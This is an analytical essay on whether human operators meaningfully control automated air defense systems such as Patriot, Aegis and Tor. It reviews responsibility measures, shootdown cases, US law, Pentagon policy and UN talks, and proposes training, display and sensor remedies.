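ResQu's formula uses the machine's label and the operator's decision but not the object's true identity. This omission does little harm in the theoretical version, because an ideal operator departs from the label only for a good reason, but real operators may depart from it without one.

If 9,000 tracks labeled friendly, which the operator leaves alone, are added to the 1,000 labeled hostile, the operator who vetoes 100 launches at random and the skilled operator who vetoes 100 and catches 40 errors both have a share of 11 percent. The operator who makes 13 well-chosen vetoes has a share of 2 percent but is the only one of the three to reduce harm. The share measures how much the operator affects the outcome. Showing whether that effect is good requires a second measure, such as sensitivity or harm prevented.

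The human share can also be misleading when operators run out of time. Douer and Meyer found that approval and veto control can produce the same share, because in their model the operator always makes the final decision and uses the same information under both. They state that this holds only if time is ignored. Suppose an overloaded operator has no time to review 300 of 1,000 hostile tracks and agrees with the system on all the others. Under veto control, the system fires on all 1,000, and the human share is 0. Under approval control, it does not fire on those 300, and the formula gives a share of 24 percent. The operator has exercised no judgment in either case, so the log has to record whether the operator decided to hold fire or made no decision.

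### When a small share still matters

An average also hides rare events. If the operator vetoes one of the 1,000 launches, the share is about 0.2 percent, but that veto may have saved everyone aboard if the target was an airliner.

The value of a rare correction depends on the stakes. In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) applied ResQu to an operator at an Israeli dairy who starts a cleaning cycle when a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty. About one alert in 4,000 is false, and acting on a false alert ruins the remaining milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. The operator can check independently by climbing a ladder and looking inside, which costs 750 shekels in lost production. The operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty 90 percent of the time. But even when an operator thinks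 a tank still has milk, the alert is right 99.8 percent of the time, so obeying every alert is cheaper and the operator's share of responsibility is zero.

That result depends on the price of milk. If a false alert cost more than about 330,000 shekels, 66 times the assumed amount, the operator should climb the ladder whenever memory contradicts the sensor. Relative to a short delay, the loss of an airliner full of people is far greater than that, although in air defense people may also die because of the delay.

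Douer and colleagues also asked five people at the dairy about an operator who obeyed a false alert and ruined a full tank. The control-room operator thought the operator in the example bore little responsibility for the loss, while the shift supervisor and two managers held that operator fully responsible. Five answers are only anecdotes, but they show how an organization can blame a person for a decision that was effectively determined by its own equipment and costs.

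An average share isn't much use for a single event, so Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, added a measure based on what the person knew at the time. In their example, a machine reports a signal. The machine's report alone would make a signal 72 percent likely, while the person's own observation alone would make it 1 percent likely. Combined, they make it 8 percent likely. This is much closer to the person's estimate than to the machine's, and the formula attributes 79 percent of the information to the person, although the machine is more accurate on average.

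The person in the example rejects a signal that turns out to be real. The decision still receives the highest score on a separate measure of reasonableness, which compares the expected value of the chosen action with that of the best one. Like Fogarty's standard for Captain Rogers, this measure excludes evidence the decision-maker never received.

### The records a unit would need

Armed forces rarely publish the error rates needed for these calculations. Combat also produces too few cases to estimate them; Patriot had 11 engagements in 2003. Engagement records also omit launches that someone stopped, so a unit that wanted to measure its operators' contribution would have to record those too.

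| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The system's label for every track, including friendly ones, with times | Shows what the system would have done alone |
| The operator's action, and whether it was deliberate or a default | Separates judgment from running out of time |
| Which other sources the operator consulted, and when | Shows whether there was an independent check |
| The object's true identity, established afterwards | Separates good vetoes from bad ones |
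| The relative cost of a missed attack and a wrongful shot, agreed in advance | Turns both kinds of error into a single result |

Much of this is technically easy to record, as the *Vincennes*' data tapes showed in 1988. An aircraft's true identity is harder to establish, because an aircraft that nobody engaged may leave before anyone identifies it.

Natural errors would also take too long to collect. At the earlier example's rate of one error every 50 shifts, an operator would need 2,500 shifts to encounter 50. Instructors can instead seed errors by inserting tracks with known wrong labels into a simulation, or into an exercise where the launchers can't fire. If operators catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, a 95 percent confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from 67 to 89 percent. If they catch 4 of 5, it runs from 38 to 96 percent, which is too wide to be very useful.

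The test also has to include odd-looking tracks that the system has labeled correctly, or an operator could get a perfect score by vetoing everything. The seeded errors should come from different faults, such as a dead IFF set, a misaligned radar and a false track, because a crew may catch one kind and miss another. They should also be rare and unannounced, since operators who expect a trick will check more carefully than usual. Keeping the errors rare makes the test slow, so the unit may have to pool results from many crews.

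A test could run the same tracks with the system alone, with the crew alone and without the system's labels, and with both together. Comparing the results would show whether the crew and the system together do better than the system alone. An armed force could publish these results without revealing how its software classifies targets. Douer and Meyer point out that even a rough ratio of human to machine sensitivity can narrow the human share to a limited range.

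## The argument that the check has become nominal, and the replies to it

Armed forces rarely publish the records that would show whether operators' checks change the outcome, so the debate relies mostly on system designs and accident inquiries. Bode and Watts use both to argue that human control over air defense has become "effectively meaningless" in some situations. In such situations, the operator may still approve each launch, but the check is nominal because it almost never changes what the system would have done.

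Critics call the operator's control "meaningless" in two senses. In the first, control lacks significance if the system's speed, the complexity of the task and the pressure of the moment leave no room to deliberate. In the second, control has come to mean less over the decades as machines took over one task after another. A single well-documented engagement could show that an operator had no room to deliberate, but showing a decline requires comparing older and newer systems.

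### The premises

The argument has five premises:

1. Armed forces have given air defense systems more and more of the work, so operators have moved from active control to passive supervision.
2. The role left to the operator is "minimal but impossibly complex".
3. An operator meaningfully controls an attack only with a working understanding of how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, enough understanding of the situation, and the capacity to scrutinize the system's choice instead of over-trusting it. The operator must also be able to abort the attack.
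4. In real engagements, operators often cannot meet these conditions.
5. Control at the moment of use is decisive, so careful design and testing beforehand cannot replace it.

If all five are true, a person can press the switch without meaningfully controlling the attack. Bode and Watts add that decades of operating this way have created a tacit norm among governments and armed forces that such a small human role is acceptable.

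The phrase "minimal but impossibly complex" describes two sides of the operator's job. The operator does very little, perhaps pressing one switch, but to press it with good reason would have to know what the radar measured, how the software interpreted it, what else is flying nearby and which of these might be wrong.

Hawley similarly complained that "a warm body" at the console can satisfy a rule requiring human control. Bode and Watts also think that operators are unintentionally "set up to fail", which raises the question of who should take the blame when they fail.

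As evidence, Bode and Watts catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defense systems from around the world. They also studied four systems involved in mistaken shootdowns: Aegis, Buk, Tor and Patriot. The catalogue can show what the systems can do, but not how operators used the authority they still had. The claim that operators can't meet the three conditions in practice therefore depends mainly on the four case studies.

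### Cases chosen because they failed

Each of the four systems had shot down the wrong aircraft. Such cases are good evidence of how a check fails, but they can't show how often it fails. Suppose that over the same ten years, one armed force's system mislabels 100 friendly aircraft as hostile and operators stop 96 of the launches, while another's mislabels four and operators stop none. Each force shoots down four friendly aircraft, and its investigators write four reports about operators who missed a mistake. The two sets of reports could look much the same, although the first force's operators caught 96 percent of the system's errors and the second's caught none.

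The number of successful engagements doesn't show whether the operator's check is meaningful. Nine of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 were against real ballistic missiles, but an operator who approved everything would have had the same nine successes. Only a track the system has mislabeled tests whether the operator can catch an error. Two such tracks ended in launches, and the engagement count leaves out any that a crew recognized in time.

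Launches that operators withheld would be better evidence, but the known examples are unclear. The captain of the *Sides* held fire on Iran Air Flight 655. The *Gettysburg* targeted a third American jet without firing at it. If its radar was on at the time, the Tor crew near Tehran let four airliners pass before firing on Flight 752. The published accounts of these cases don't show an operator refusing a launch that the system had recommended.

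Some cases also fit the argument better than others. Patriot fits it best, because in 2003 the computer produced a wrong label and the crew acted on it. Aboard the *Vincennes*, people made the wrong identification, and no public account shows that the Tor's software displayed the airliner to its operator as a missile. Even less is known about what the Buk crew saw. These cases support the claim that operators can lack situation awareness or an independent source, but they are weaker evidence that automation took the decision away from them.

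Bode and Watts have a partial answer, because they limit their main conclusion to "specific targeting decisions" in some situations, and a few good cases are enough to support that. They also ask states to disclose how they operate these systems, which could provide the missing comparison. But the broader claims, that control has steadily lost meaning and that the whole practice has set a norm, need evidence from ordinary engagements as well as from disasters.

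A researcher who selects cases also has to know what happened in them. Early accounts blamed ground-based air defenses for the loss of the three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, but a later report blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. If the later report is right, the incident belongs in a study of pilots, and anyone who counted it as a failure at an air defense console would have to remove it.

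### From control to supervision

The general shift toward supervision is hard to dispute, but the history of Patriot complicates the idea that it was gradual. In the account published by CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, Hawley describes Patriot's semi-automatic mode as only slightly more automated than Hawk, the system before it, and the automatic mode as a significant jump. A switch on the console determined which mode a crew was using.

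Armies can also reverse the shift, as the U.S. Army did when it restricted Patriot crews to manual engagement of aircraft. A similar restriction applied to defenses against small drones. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, an official in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, told reporters that his forces had no authority to take the human out of the loop (quoted in DiNapoli, 2026, *The End of the Loop*).

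Bode and Watts acknowledge that experts' warnings have led to "some tactical changes in operating practices", but they object that nobody has reconsidered whether more automation is desirable at all. The objection seems fair for ballistic missile defense, where the trend toward automation continued. For aircraft, the Army's restriction on automatic engagement was a substantial change, since it reversed what happens if the operator does nothing.

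DiNapoli, a U.S. Army lawyer, raises the more basic difficulty that whether somebody is in the loop or on it depends on where one draws the loop. His example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if it includes steering and deciding when to switch the feature on, but is on the loop, watching, if it includes only the adjustment of speed.

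The same ambiguity affects Patriot. In automatic mode, the console operator is on the loop for each launch. But somebody chose that mode, set the weapons control status and decided where to put the battery, and that person was in the loop if the loop includes those decisions. Some of the apparent shift from control to supervision may therefore reflect how writers define the loop. Bode and Watts deliberately limit it to the individual attack because they think control matters most there. Their finding about individual attacks can be correct even if armed forces have kept considerable control over everything else.

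It is also uncertain how effective earlier human control was. The first antiaircraft gunners had plenty of control but little information to tell friend from enemy. A modern operator who approves a computer's choice has less freedom but may still make a better decision if IFF and a data link are working. An operator who does less is therefore not necessarily worse at identifying targets.

### A small role with large demands

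The word "impossibly" is too strong for air defense as a whole. A crew watching a slow aircraft 100 kilometers away may have more than ten minutes to check it, and the crew of the *Sides* recognized a civil transponder code about three minutes before the *Vincennes* fired. The word is much closer to the truth for a supersonic missile at low altitude, or for an automatic engagement that the operator has a few seconds to veto.

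People disagree about how short that veto can be. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give people at least five seconds to decide before a weapon fires, with exclusions for time-critical defensive systems. One objection is that an enemy whose weapons act at machine speed would gain an advantage. The group replies that American forces already operate with delays, and that even Aegis and Patriot leave supervisors a window in the "low single-digit seconds". It cites this as an example of keeping decisions within human comprehension.

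The three-second figure is shorter than the 15 seconds Cummings and her colleagues gave for a Patriot veto, and it is better evidence for Bode and Watts's argument than against it. In three seconds, an operator might repeat an IFF query but could hardly consult any other source. The figure shows that an operator can interrupt the system, but not that the operator can find out whether the system is wrong.

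The three conditions for meaningful control also have a gap, because they don't require a source of information outside the system. A Patriot operator in Kuwait who knew the software's weaknesses, expected returning jets and was prepared to doubt the computer would arguably have met all three, but would still have had no independent way to test the Tornado's label. Bode and Watts ask for outside sources elsewhere in their work, and adding these to the list of conditions would make it harder to satisfy with training alone.

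The conditions also don't specify a threshold. DiNapoli criticizes the phrase "in the loop" because it sets no minimum quality for the human contribution, so an organization can put a person anywhere in the process and claim to comply. "Sufficient" situational understanding could have the same problem, because a government could declare that its crews understand enough, and without a test such as seeded errors, nobody outside could contradict it.

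### Control before the engagement

Many defenders of current systems argue that the decisions that matter come before the target appears. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, an article from West Point's Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war, uses Aegis as an example. The commander of an Aegis ship selects among doctrines rather than approving every intercept. Doctrines are sets of instructions that give the system more or less autonomy against different kinds of threat, and the system acts within them. The commander can make that choice at human speed and leave a record of it.

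The Lieber Institute article describes a more general version proposed by David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Commanders would assign weights to the considerations that the law of war requires, the machine would choose the best action according to those weights, and a log would let others audit the result. The commander who set the weights would bear responsibility. That commander would have more control than a Patriot crew choosing among ready-made sets of identification weights, provided the commander understood what each weight did.

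The shootdowns offer considerable support for this reply. Closing Tehran's airport, tightening Patriot's criteria or testing the Tornado's transponder after takeoff would not have required an operator to make a better judgment than a computer in under a minute. Measures like the first two also protect every aircraft on the same route, not just the one an operator is checking.

But people did make the earlier decisions in those cases, and made them badly. One such decision was the standing order that American ships label every aircraft from Iran "assumed enemy", which helped mislead the crew of the *Vincennes*. People who decide earlier have more time, but they know less about the aircraft that will appear. A commander can plan for returning jets in general without knowing that one will have a dead transponder.

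Bode and Watts accept that technology and limits on where and how a weapon operates are important parts of control. But they consider the operator's interaction with the machine decisive because it happens at the point of use, while much of the other control comes during research and development. DiNapoli, by contrast, argues that the fixation on the human's place in the loop makes people overlook this earlier involvement. He would keep meaningful human control as the Pentagon's standard but let commanders and developers establish it in various ways and at different stages.

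The two positions are closer than they first appear. The operator has little left to correct if the settings cover every likely situation, but if they don't, somebody has to notice the exception during the engagement. The Lieber Institute article, which is sympathetic to choosing a program in advance, also concludes that the program "cannot be the whole solution". The late check matters more when a battery often meets situations its planners did not expect, which probably happens most in the first days of a war.

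### When a check adds errors

Some critics go further and argue that armed forces should be willing to remove the check. The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood and others who defend weapons without a human check point out that human intervention can lower accuracy. If the aim is to kill fewer people by mistake, and the machine makes fewer mistakes without an operator, requiring one leads to more deaths.

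This happened in Douer and Meyer's experiments, where students with poor judgment overruled a good machine too often. *Designing Lethal Decisions*, an essay from the Modern War Institute, also at West Point, adds that oversight works best where mistakes are visible and somebody can revisit the decision, as in traffic management. In a crisis, people have to act quickly on incomplete information, so their oversight corrects fewer errors. The essay argues that this undermines the common belief that higher stakes make a human in the loop more essential.

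The essay's reasoning applies more to time pressure than to high stakes. The two often occur together in air defense, but a crew with ten minutes to identify a distant airliner faces very high stakes and still has time to ask for a flight plan.

Averages can also mislead if a machine's mistakes come in clusters. For example, a battery might operate on 1,000 nights, with 20 friendly aircraft passing each night. The system alone makes no mistakes on 999 nights, but on the remaining night a wrong setting makes it attack all 20 aircraft. With a crew in control, the battery mistakenly shoots down 10 friendly aircraft over the 999 ordinary nights because of the crew's own errors. On the bad night, the crew notices something is wrong after two shootdowns and stops the system.

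| | Aircraft lost on 999 ordinary nights | Lost on the bad night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| System and crew | 10 | 2 | 12 |

In this example, the crew makes the battery perform worse on ordinary nights but still saves eight aircraft overall. It never successfully checks a target in advance, but it helps because somebody can recognize a disaster under way and stop it. A crew won't always do so, since the *Gettysburg* fired at a second jet about a minute after the first, but the possibility is a reason to keep a person with a stop switch even when the approval of each target has become nominal. If the fault affected only one aircraft, the same crew would do more harm than good.

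Wood's side and Bode and Watts start from a similar observation, that people often can't check a machine working at full speed. Wood's side would remove the check if it adds errors, while Bode and Watts would forbid weapons that leave the operator unable to meet the three conditions. Bode and Watts propose meaningful control as a legal obligation, so a lower error rate would not by itself satisfy them. They also acknowledge that training has limits.

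The case for removing the operator's check is strong for ballistic missiles, which leave very little time for it, but weak for aircraft, particularly where airliners fly.

### Who takes the blame

When a nominal check fails, the operator's approval can make a design failure look like the operator's own. The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case, although developers and commanders had contributed to the accident. Iran's investigators examined the operator's actions but not the rest of the military's conduct, so their inquiry could hardly have found anyone above the operator responsible.

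However, operators don't always take the blame. The British board spread responsibility for the Tornado's loss widely, and the *Vincennes* inquiry found no culpable conduct by anyone aboard.

Operators can also share responsibility with designers. The Tor operator could not reach his command, but according to Iran, the procedure required him to hold fire in that situation. A poor design can make a mistake more likely without making it unavoidable, and an inquiry can examine both the design and the operator's decision. The charge is most convincing where the operator followed training, had no contrary evidence and the computer mislabeled the target, as in the loss of the Tornado.

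### A habit or a norm

Bode and Watts define a norm as an understanding of what is appropriate that guides behavior, though it may hold only within a particular group. Diplomats have generally considered air defense systems unproblematic because they assume that strict limits on their use amount to meaningful control. According to Bode and Watts, each purchase and deployment makes the operator's reduced role seem more normal, so practice has already lowered the standard by the time diplomats try to define meaningful human control.

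Bode has since developed the idea. Bode (2025) cites a 2023 article that contrasts norms arising from practice with those that governments work out in public debate.

It is difficult to tell a tacit norm from a habit. Many armies might use automatic modes because ballistic missiles leave them no choice, while still regarding human approval as the proper standard. The way armed forces explain their practice can help show which it is. If they treat automatic fire as an exception that needs a special reason, they still hold the old norm. The American rules for Patriot, which distinguish aircraft from ballistic missiles, look more like an exception than a general acceptance of nominal checks.

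Other evidence favors Bode and Watts, although some of the understanding is now explicit. As DiNapoli reports, the head of North American air defense told a Senate committee in February 2020 that the military had to move from "human in the loop" toward "human on the loop" to make decisions fast enough. He would still have had people make the decisions that ethically required a person. In 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said he no longer thought that every autonomous decision could have a human in the loop. Defense One (2025) quotes an AI director at the defense contractor Booz Allen Hamilton describing the same move in fire control for missile defense, with people in a more supervisory role.

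These officials and contractors justified the change by the need for speed. They did not claim, at least in these remarks, that decades of air defense had made it acceptable. Their statements show that influential people accept a smaller human role, but not that past practice led them to accept it, since the need for speed alone could have persuaded them.

The five-second proposal may be better evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation want to guarantee people time to decide, and they too observe that political debate has treated autonomy in weapons as a future problem, although Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot have had it for decades. Yet their proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems. If even advocates of a minimum decision time accept less in air defense, Bode and Watts are probably right that a lower standard has taken hold there. But an explicit exemption also limits how far that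 standard spreads, because it implies that other weapons should meet a higher one.

Finding out whether the lower standard is spreading requires studying other weapons too, as Bode and Watts called for. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts told the UK Parliament that he and Bode were preparing a study of loitering munitions, which circle over an area before attacking a target. He also urged Britain to acknowledge that weapons with autonomous functions are already widely used and to learn from how states operate them.

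### What American law requires

Section 224 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 100-180* (1987), a defense authorization act, requires an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" before certain defenses may fire, but the section is in the part of the act on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's program for stopping nuclear missiles. It forbids federal agencies to plan, fund or support command systems that would let those defenses fire without such a decision.

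The section covers only strategic defense against ballistic missiles in the boost phase, when the rocket's engines are burning, and the post-boost phase, when the missile releases its warheads. Patriot intercepts ballistic missiles near the end of their flight, as well as aircraft and cruise missiles, so the section doesn't apply to it. Elsewhere, the same act set aside about $26.5 million for defenses against shorter-range missiles, partly to let Patriot and Hawk exchange data, but it did not attach the requirement for a human decision to that work.

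Even for the weapons it covers, the section requires so little of the person who decides that Hawley's "warm body" could arguably comply, given sufficient rank. It doesn't mention independent evidence, a minimum time or an understanding of the system. It doesn't state whether each shot needs its own decision or one decision could release many interceptors.

The 1987 law is apparently still in force. The notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* summarize section 224 without recording a repeal, although they record that Congress repealed several neighboring missile defense provisions in December 2024. The section may soon matter more than it has for decades. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) describe President Trump's order of January 2025, which called for large numbers of interceptors in space that could hit missiles in the boost phase. They oppose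 the interceptors as expensive and easy to circumvent. If the United States builds them for strategic defense, their command system will need the affirmative human decision that the law requires.

A newer provision comes closer to ordinary air defense. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on Privatized or Subscription-based Missile Defense Intercept Capabilities*, only federal officers, federal employees and members of the armed forces may decide to engage "airborne or spaceborne threats" with missile defenses that physically intercept them. It could well cover Patriot. The provision may not rule out automatic fire, although a literal reading might, since software is neither an officer nor an employee. Its purpose is to keep contractors from selling interceptions as a service, and a government lawyer could argue that the soldier who switched on the automatic mode made the decision. Like the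 1987 law, it doesn't require the person to check anything.

### Pentagon policy and the UN talks

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09, was first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the 2023 text, designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The directive doesn't require a person to approve every target. It also exempts some weapons from an extra review by senior officials. These include operator-supervised systems that defend crewed bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, a description that fits Phalanx and many uses of Patriot.

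DiNapoli notes that the United States has not expressly adopted a single standard for AI in targeting. He argues that the Pentagon already applies meaningful human control in effect, though disjointedly, through rules that cover different stages of a weapon's life. This is plausible if testing, training and rules of engagement count as control. It is much less plausible under Bode and Watts's narrower definition, because an operator in automatic mode can comply with the directive while having only a few seconds to stop a launch. The directive's word "appropriate" allows both readings, and it also allows an operator who is present but exercises no real judgment.

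Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons. Bode and Watts want these talks to produce a treaty that makes meaningful human control a positive obligation and writes the three conditions into law. The talks had produced no such treaty by early October 2026. The expert group holding them had a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. The group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November.

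A draft the group discussed in 2025 referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Its effect on air defense depends on how states interpret the context. They could require a real check before firing on aircraft and accept automatic fire at ballistic missiles, or they could decide that a nominal check is enough for any engagement that lasts only seconds. The group works by consensus, so a single state that operates these systems can block a stricter text.

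## What can make the check work, and what it costs

Armed forces can improve the operator's check without waiting for a treaty. For the check to work, the operator needs an independent source of information, time to consult it, the ability to interpret it and the power to act on it. Most remedies improve only one or two of these, and some take up time the operator needs for the others.

### Training for what the drills leave out

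Training mainly improves interpretation. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) distinguish routine expertise, which a crew uses when everything works, from adaptive expertise, which it needs when the automation is wrong or the situation fits no drill. Adaptive expertise builds on routine expertise, so crews still need drills. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended in 2004 that Patriot crews also train on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". For example, an instructor might add a returning jet with a dead transponder without warning the crew.

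The Army soon had evidence that its existing training was too weak. In 2005 and 2006, a unit prepared for an operational test of new Patriot software, which the Army had developed partly to correct the problems of 2003. Hawley, whose team observed the preparation, reports that the unit completed its training events but that individuals and crews did not meet their performance goals. Even with the new software, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections, were still "all-too-frequent" during the test.

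Hawley's team then worked with the Army's Air Defense School to try a different approach, which he describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Expert operators trained soldiers from an operational Patriot unit, using new lessons and stand-alone equipment. The lessons used deliberate practice, in which trainees work repeatedly on specific weaknesses and get feedback each time. Hawley calls the results positive, both for how well the training worked and how people received it, but he gives no figures.

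After the trial, the Army let units acquire the stand-alone equipment but did little to adopt deliberate practice, which Hawley's team considered the most important part of the reform. By 2017, according to Hawley, trainees were practicing incidents like those of 2003 and learning how to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a track. But training had not become much longer, and similar mistakes still occurred in software tests, especially when events departed from the script.

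Expertise requires time above all. Armed Forces Journal cites research showing that it takes several years of full-time work to reach even a journeyman's level, while the Army's personnel system usually reassigns soldiers before then. To keep people at the console longer, the Army would have to find others to fill their next posts and a way to promote those who stay.

Drzymala and colleagues suggest some cheaper improvements, such as teaching operators why the system acts as it does, as well as which switch to press, and running team scenarios away from the equipment. They also want evaluators to measure supervisory skills directly. Evaluators now look mostly at results, such as whether the crew destroyed the missile or avoided fratricide, and a crew can get a good result by luck.

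Even excellent training can't supply missing evidence, which the crew that shot down the Tornado also lacked.

### More people in the decision

The Army also considered whether two console operators were enough. The 2006 software test included a Fire Coordination Center, a larger team in the battalion command post modeled on the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. If the center worked, its team would take over the decision to fire. More people can make several checks at once, and a battalion post monitors more of the airspace than one battery, so the change could provide both time for the checks and independent sources for them.

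Hawley wrote that the Army would first have to show that the center was fast enough and made decisions more accurate. He put the time for the engagement decision in the Tornado case at under 10 seconds, while the British board estimated about a minute. The two figures may measure different parts of the engagement. If the shorter one is typical, a larger team would barely have time for one exchange.

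The *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg* both had a large team of this kind. On the *Vincennes*, extra people repeated a false report instead of correcting it. A larger crew is therefore most useful if one member is assigned to look for evidence against the current identification and has no other work while doing so.

### Displays that show the evidence

After the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, the U.S. Navy began a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes tests in which experienced officers used the Navy's existing displays. The officers confused track numbers, misremembered climbing aircraft as descending, and sometimes kept their initial assessment of a threat regardless of new information. All three mistakes resemble ones that investigators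 found or suspected aboard the *Vincennes*.

The researchers built a prototype display for a ship's captain and tactical action officer. One panel plots an aircraft's altitude against its distance and replays its history when an officer selects it. In the version Morrison and colleagues describe, an arrow beside the altitude shows whether the aircraft is climbing, level or descending. Another panel lists the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with the assumptions an officer must make to accept it. To treat an aircraft as a threat, for example, the officer may have to assume that it is armed. Seeing that assumption listed, the officer might send a friendly fighter to look.

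The prototype helps operators interpret evidence by making it quicker to read and harder to overlook. The researchers designed it to present data already in the ship's system, so it isn't an independent source. It could have shown the *Vincennes*' officers that Flight 655 was climbing, but it would not have corrected the rotated radar picture near Tehran.

Eight expert teams tested an earlier version of the prototype in a simulator. Each team ran four crowded peacekeeping scenarios with many ambiguous aircraft, two with the prototype and two without it.

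| Measure | Result with the prototype |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified early and midway through | Significantly more |
| Critical contacts identified late | About the same |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | Significantly more |
| Warnings sent and fire-control radars pointed at aircraft | No difference |
| Messages exchanging basic sensor data | Significantly fewer |
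| Average rating of usefulness | 5.97 out of 7 |

The fall in routine messages is encouraging, since the false altitude on the *Vincennes* spread by voice. The extra defensive actions are harder to interpret. A crew may defend itself more often because it distinguishes threats better or because it needs less evidence before acting. The researchers didn't report how often teams fired on harmless aircraft, which would be needed to tell the two apart. The officers rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding mistaken engagements, but these ratings are opinions. The experiment also tested all the panels together, so it can't show how much any one of them helped.

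Officers in a hurry may not read the evidence panel, which helps them build an explanation for what they see. In an earlier analysis that Morrison and colleagues cite, only 12 percent of the steps in assessing a situation involved building such an explanation, while 87 percent involved matching the situation to a familiar pattern. In the experiment, captains and action officers mostly used the panels they could read at a glance.

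The Navy also planned to combine the displays with training. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) describes a comparison between eight six-person teams that would get both and eight that would get neither. The full TADMUS training would have taken about 12.5 hours, so the researchers cut it to about five and a half: a computer course on decision making, a short workshop on teamwork, and two practice scenarios. After each scenario, the team would replay the difficult moments and discuss its mistakes. The comparison could show whether the displays and training worked together, but could not separate their effects.

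A few hours of such training cost far less than years at a console, although they can't teach the same depth of knowledge. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe a self-paced trainer based on the TADMUS findings. It came at a time when the Navy was moving more of its training onto ships because of smaller budgets and crews.

Displays could also warn of faulty sensors, which would have been valuable on the *Gettysburg*. One way is to count how many aircraft already known to be friendly fail to answer an IFF query. In the earlier example, a working set gets no reply from 5 percent of friendly aircraft, and there is a 10 percent chance that the set is broken. If one known friend is silent, the odds of a broken set rise from 1 to 9 to

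*(1/9) × (1/0.05) = 2.2*

which is a probability of 69 percent. If a second is silent too, the odds are 44 to 1, or 98 percent. The software could make this calculation continuously and mark every missing reply as unreliable once the probability passed a limit.

This assumes that friendly transponders fail independently. If a whole squadron loaded the wrong code, the warning would wrongly indicate a fault in the ship's equipment, but it would still be correct that the lack of a reply was no longer evidence of a hostile aircraft. The drawback is another alert on a crowded screen. Operators may ignore it or switch it off if it appears too often, as the 1987 Patriot manual allowed them to do with jamming alerts.

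### Another sensor or another link

If an operator's check has no independent source of evidence, only adding one can make the check meaningful. The simplest example is a camera on the launcher, which works even when the radio network is down. The camera costs money, someone has to watch it, and cloud can make it useless when the crew needs it.

Civil air traffic data could protect airliners more reliably. A launcher could get flight plans and radar tracks from air traffic control over a data link, or it could carry its own receiver for ADS-B, the signal in which most airliners broadcast their identity and position. A receiver transmits nothing, so it doesn't reveal the launcher's location, and it works even when the military network is overloaded.

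Such a receiver might have saved Flight 752. Air traffic control was receiving the aircraft's transponder signal, so a receiver beside the launcher would probably have picked it up too. An airliner calculates the position it broadcasts using its own navigation equipment. By comparing his radar with a separate map of these positions, the operator could therefore have seen an airliner leaving Tehran where his radar showed nothing, and a radar target where no airliner was reporting. That mismatch would have been a strong hint that the radar picture was rotated. Software that drew both on the same misaligned display might have hidden the mismatch.

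The signal can be wrong or missing in war. ADS-B has no encryption or authentication, so an attacker can broadcast signals for an airliner that doesn't exist. Jamming satellite navigation can make a real airliner report the wrong position, and military aircraft often don't broadcast at all. A crew can reasonably treat a signal as a reason to pause and look further, but not as proof that the aircraft is safe. Nor should it treat a missing signal as evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

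The check also depends on how the software combines sources. Grigoraș and Mușat expect future counter-drone systems to merge data from every available sensor into one common picture. That should help an operator who would otherwise have to watch five screens. But if the merged picture shows only the result, the operator can't see when the camera and radar data conflict. A display suited to triangulation would show which sensors support an identification, which contradict it, and where each sensor's information came from.

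### Different rules for missiles, drones and aircraft

A rule about who has to act can give operators more power to stop a launch while requiring very little added equipment. After the launcher-standby arrangement failed in the F/A-18 case, the Army added a setting called Weapon Safe, under which operators have to consent explicitly to each engagement, so an order to ready the launchers no longer has to also serve as permission to fire. According to Armed Forces Journal, the setting has the same effect as standby without the drawback.

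Consent takes the operator time for every target. That is usually acceptable against one aircraft. But Hawley thinks a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who stay too closely involved, and he regards a high level of automation as clearly necessary in that case. The American rules reflect this difference by being stricter for aircraft than for ballistic missiles.

These rules still fail to protect an aircraft that the computer has labeled as a missile. One way to reduce the danger would be to permit automatic fire only at tracks that no crewed aircraft could produce, such as one descending steeply at 1,500 meters per second. A label alone would not be enough. The Tornado was descending toward an air base at an aircraft's speed, so a strict limit would have left the decision to the crew. But the system would also no longer fire automatically at slower anti-radiation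 missiles, and the crew would have to recognize a real one themselves.

A limit on speed doesn't protect against a false track, which can have any speed the faulty radar gives it. Hawley believes the interceptor in the F/A-18 case flew toward a ballistic missile that did not exist, searched for it with its own seeker, and found the jet instead. To prevent a repeat, the rule could also require a second radar to detect the target, but a battery with no working link would then have to either hold fire or go back to relying on one radar.

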